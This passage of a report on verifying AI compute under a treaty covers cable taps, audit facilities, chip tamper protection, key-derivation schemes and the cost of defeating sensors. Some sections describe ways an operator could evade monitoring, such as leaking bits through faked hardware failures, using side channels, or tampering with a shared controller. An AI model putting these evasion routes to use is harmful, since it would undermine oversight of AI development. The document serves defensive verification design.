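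This argument is convincing for the taps, which do one simple task that the operator can repeat. The audit facility is harder to defend, because the verifier's programmable computers would handle the operator's models and customer data. A dishonest machine could leak one bit each time it deliberately disagreed with the others, so the two sides would have to limit the number of disagreements.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* could eventually replace the facility. They let the operator prove cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing its data. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, so 300 checks would take one GPU about three days. But these proofs use whole numbers, and nobody has yet reproduced a GPU's exact rounding inside one.

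The main alternative is monitoring built into or beside the chips, such as flexHEG. The table's estimates for this approach come from Petrie and Aarne.

| | Taps on the cables | Monitoring built into or beside the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | The aim is weeks or months, using existing accelerators | Two to four years if new parts fit existing servers, and longer if the chips have to change |
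| Trust | Each side trusts its own devices, and both inspect the splitters and guard the building | Both sides trust the manufacturer or a jointly checked processor |
| Cost | About 0.01% of the data centre's cost or less at its edge, and roughly 0.2–1.5% for links between GPUs | $10–100 million to develop a working system, plus the cost of making and installing it |
| Evidence | Only data that crosses a tapped cable | Potentially every instruction the chip receives |

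Cankaya estimates that the tap hardware for a site with 200,000 GPUs would cost $885,000, even if traffic were 100 times greater than expected. That excludes storage, guards, inspectors and the audit facility, which taps also need. Taps are still the faster option, particularly for chips already in use.

Much of this equipment is needed only because two parties distrust each other. An owner looking for an intruder can read the traffic directly, without hashes or an audit facility, as long as the intruder doesn't control the recorder.

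### What escapes the record

**People** can carry results out of the building on a storage device or remember them, so the verifier has to monitor who enters and what equipment they touch.

**Work that is useful inside the cluster** may require sending out very little data. An operator who secretly tests 1,000 ways of training a model needs only 10 bits to report which was best. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 200,000 GPUs could leak about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures and choosing where each reply breaks off, enough for about 100 such reports. The design also doesn't limit hidden instructions coming in, because customers' prompts can contain almost anything. So the original reasoning holds best for large results, such as the weights of a new model.

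A verifier could look for this kind of work with taps between the machines inside the cluster, but many of the fastest links are copper cables, whose signals an optical splitter can't copy. Tapping them would require help from the manufacturers and at least a year of preparation. Another option is to slow the internal links enough to prevent large-scale training but not inference, although methods such as DiLoCo would weaken this limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits affected training and inference differently.

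Records of a cluster's traffic can miss data sent through forgotten cables, by radio or through the power supply. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes combining enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections, and puts the cost of materials at less than 1% of the cluster's cost. Encryption could also hinder an audit. If confidential computing keeps the keys inside the hardware, the operator may be unable to supply the unencrypted data.

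**Undeclared sites** have no taps, so the verifier has to find them by other means.

### What exists so far

Many of the components are already in commercial use. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, so that regulators can check trades later. Researchers have built a gateway that removes hidden messages from packets at 100 gigabits a second, but its owner has to trust it. Nobody has built the version in which two rivals check each other.

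Cankaya and colleagues have run their gateway only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second. The 100,000-GPU cluster in their storage estimate would need about 8,000 times that speed. The group expects that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The audit facility, with its three independent clusters, is still a design.

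## Protecting chips and sensors from physical tampering

Network taps, current probes and attestation keys all have to work inside the operator's building. An operator with physical access is therefore the hardest adversary to monitor, because evidence of a violation has to come from devices the operator holds. The operator can work on a device in private for months, practise on identical ones and throw away any it ruins. Someone with undeclared chips may be harder to catch, but the verifier has no devices at their site.

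Electricity companies have a similar problem, because customers can tamper with the meters in their homes, though few households have laboratory equipment to do it with. A chip owner who is looking for an intruder mostly avoids the problem by locking the server room.

### Resistance, evidence and response

*Tamper resistance* makes a device hard to open or alter, as a strong lock does for a box. *Tamper evidence* means an attempt leaves a mark that an inspector can find, such as a torn paper seal. *Tamper response* means the device detects an attempt and acts immediately, for instance by erasing its keys.

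Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking past work, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices without leaving signs. Tamper evidence deters an operator that wants to appear compliant, but not one that has decided to abandon a treaty openly. A guarantee about future use therefore needs a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator.

A chip can still multiply matrices after its keys are erased, so disabling it after tampering would take something more. One proposal is to put a charged capacitor beside the chip that can release a damaging voltage. This would suit existing designs because the main chip stays the same. Another is to spread thousands of one-time switches through a new chip that permanently break its circuits when triggered. Both would make false alarms expensive, because each one would destroy a working accelerator. If each accelerator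 had one false alarm per century on average, a site with 10,000 would lose 100 a year.

### What each protection detects

A protective mesh is a fine pattern of conductor in the wall of an enclosure. A monitoring circuit measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge). Drilling or cutting through the wall changes the reading. Radio waves inside a sealed enclosure can also reveal tampering, because a foreign object changes how they reflect. However, researchers have tested one prototype of this kind only with metal probes.

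Some attacks leave the enclosure intact and push the chip outside its normal operating conditions, so that it makes a mistake during a security check. Sensors for abnormal voltage, laser light, radiation and temperature can detect these attacks. Texas Instruments describes application processors that already contain power, temperature and clock-frequency monitors. Such sensors can respond within milliseconds, but they need a battery to keep working when the operator unplugs the machine.

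A *physically unclonable function*, or PUF, derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. For example, when the power comes on, some memory cells tend to start as 1 and others as 0, in a pattern particular to each chip. The chip regenerates the key from this pattern whenever it needs it, so it doesn't have to store the key while switched off and needs no battery.

Petrie and Aarne suggest deriving the device's key from the electrical properties of the mesh. Cutting the mesh would then destroy the key, and the device could no longer sign reports or decrypt its data. But generating a key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, and the key is exposed inside the chip while in use. The enclosure should therefore force an attacker to break the mesh before reaching the circuits that hold the key.

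Losing the key stops an accelerator only if the key unlocks something essential, such as the firmware. If all chips run the same firmware, one leaked copy could make every disabled chip usable again.

Seals and cameras detect slower kinds of tampering. Nuclear inspectors already use both, and most data centres have cameras. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne argue that an operator would still struggle to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. As with audit records, inspectors need to check only a random sample. If an operator has altered 1,000 of 10,000 accelerators, examining the seals on 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one, or 79% if the seals show tampering only half the time.

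Inspections work best unannounced, because chips are missing from the racks while they are being altered, and an operator with enough notice could put them back. If a laboratory needs two weeks to alter each chip and the operator wants 1,000 altered chips within a year, about 38 will be missing at any moment.

### Guarding a key and guarding a probe

A chip's root of trust holds a secret key. An operator who read the key once could sign false reports indefinitely, even after returning the chip to its rack. The root of trust therefore needs a mesh and sensors that trigger a circuit to erase the key before anyone can read it. The verifier also has to learn about any tampering attempt, or it might trust the same device again later. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that the verifier investigate any accelerator that fails to send one.

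A current probe's readings are reliable evidence only if its coil is still around the right cable and all the accelerator's power comes through that cable. A mesh around the recorder wouldn't help if the operator moved the coil or powered the accelerator by another route. The sealed area has to include the coil, the cable and the accelerator's other power connections, which probably means sealing the whole server. The coil holds no secret, but the recorder needs a key to sign its recordings, and that key needs the same protection as a root of trust.

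However, the probe belongs to the verifier. An inspector can replace it without warning and take the old one to a laboratory, whereas an operator is unlikely to hand over an accelerator that might contain its models. The inspector can also test the probe in place by having the chip run a known workload and checking for the expected signal.

### Products on sale and announced

The strongest commercial protection is on small security processors. FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic devices, has four security levels. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, a level 4 device should stay secure even when someone forces it to operate outside its normal range. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with this rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although an older IBM device had been broken. Neither company publishes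 much about how its protection works, so a verifier would find that protection hard to judge.

Heat makes protective enclosures difficult to adapt to accelerators. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. An enclosure between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. An enclosure around both has to let air or liquid through. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the air openings with metal foam that leaves no straight path inside. Liquid coolant could instead stay in a closed loop and pass its heat through the enclosure wall.

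In November 2026, AMD announced Versal TR, a set of three chips with built-in protection. They combine ordinary processor cores, AI circuits and reprogrammable logic. The wiring in a chip covers one side of its transistors, but the back is plain silicon. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* explains that AMD bonds a second piece of silicon containing sensors across the whole back of the chip. If someone damages or removes this layer, the chip won't start.

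*AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the intended customers as organisations in defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and finance. Many such organisations now build their own combinations of enclosures and special chips. AMD expects to provide the first samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028.

The fastest Versal TR chip performs up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a fifth of an H100's peak, so these chips are not substitutes for data-centre GPUs. A verifier might get more use from them in a monitoring processor beside an accelerator.

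No leading data-centre accelerator appears to have comparable protection. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes isolation and encryption for the company's recent GPUs, but neither detects someone opening the chip.

### What vendors promise about physical attacks

Physical attacks have already defeated commercial confidential-computing products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) acknowledges one successful attack but says the company plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside the scope of its confidential-computing feature, SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise states that, despite new research, the company still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope.

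NVIDIA's protection excludes only sophisticated physical attacks. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it covers "basic" ones, such as recording the traffic between the host and the GPU. But the protection also relies on the host's processor, so the attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from theirs matter for the GPU too.

Vendors sometimes fix problems they consider outside their threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different problem that also required physical access, which AMD considered out of scope. But a verifier can't rely on such fixes, because they are voluntary.

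The exclusions are reasonable for most cloud customers, because a large cloud company guards its buildings and would lose business if it attacked its customers' data. Under a treaty, however, that company is the suspect, so the vendors exclude the case that the verifier worries about. A signed report from such a machine is strong evidence only if the operator has had no chance to tamper with the hardware.

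In *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, AMD similarly tells customers not to expect its older 7-Series reprogrammable chips to keep their configuration secret from someone who physically possesses them. Where the risk is high, AMD recommends considering tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures. A monitoring processor built from reprogrammable chips, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, might need the same precautions.

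### Security at the chip, rack and building

| Protected area | Main advantage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Tampering requires specialised equipment, and protection can begin at the factory | The manufacturer has to redesign the chip, which takes years |
| Server or rack | Standard dimensions make it easier to protect existing accelerators | Repairs require opening it, and one breach exposes every accelerator inside |
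| Building | Inspectors can begin with existing hardware, seals and cameras | It needs continuous staffing and has many people and entrances to check |

Repairs could make sealing a rack much more burdensome than it first appears. Suppose each accelerator independently has a 5% chance of failing in a year. The chance of at least one failure that year is 5% for an enclosure with a single accelerator, 34% for a server with eight, and 97.5% for a rack with 72. If each repair requires opening the rack, an inspector must attend every time or the seal soon becomes worthless.

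Spare accelerators would reduce the number of visits. A rack with 80 accelerators that needs only 72 could last about two years at that failure rate. Petrie and Aarne think spares would work better in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in the grids that link Google's AI chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between other chips.

Guarding a building well is also expensive. Thiergart and colleagues would require double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, shielded racks for the systems that hold protected models, and two-person supervision in sensitive areas. Much of this has to be designed into the building years in advance. Their standard protects an AI developer from outsiders, so the guards can work for the developer. A treaty inspector would need guards and cameras that the operator doesn't control, and the operator would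 have to accept foreign staff near its most valuable models.

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that their whole monitoring system could tolerably raise costs by 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level support. For a $1 billion data centre, that is $10–20 million, $50 million and $200 million. They also see value in putting a protected chip inside a larger protective enclosure, because the outer layer makes it harder to bring specialised tools to the inner one.

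### When more sensors raise the cost of tampering

Adding sensors helps only if the operator has to defeat them separately. If defeating sensor i costs cᵢ, and a single intervention that defeats all of them costs c₀, the operator pays

min(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, c₀)

Suppose a hundred sensors each cost $10,000 to defeat, or $1 million in total, but all report to one controller that the operator can alter for $50,000. The operator then needs to spend only $50,000, and adding another hundred sensors would not raise that cost. A shared battery, signing key or inspector could be the same kind of weak point.

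Petrie and Aarne propose a network of sensors that can each trigger the tamper response independently. TechPowerUp reports that Versal TR has a second type of voltage detector to help catch disturbances that affect two of the chip's power supplies at once. The redundant off-switches in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would run their checks at random times, so that an attacker couldn't disrupt them all with one well-timed disturbance.

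Separate devices need to be independent too. If developing an attack costs F and applying it to each device costs m, tampering with N devices costs

F + N × m

If tampering had a fixed cost of $50 million plus $1,000 per accelerator, an operator could alter 10,000 accelerators for $60 million. At $20,000 per accelerator, the total would be $250 million. If all the accelerators shared a key, the cost per accelerator could fall close to zero, because the operator would have to extract the key only once. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device difficult to estimate.

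Different kinds of evidence are harder to defeat with a single intervention. Breaking into a chip's root of trust doesn't change the current in its supply cable or the traffic through a network tap, so the operator would have to falsify all three consistently. But if the current probe and the network tap store their data on the same recorder, tampering with that recorder could defeat both. They need separate recorders and keys, preferably from different manufacturers. The verifier should also keep copies of the data outside the operator's building.
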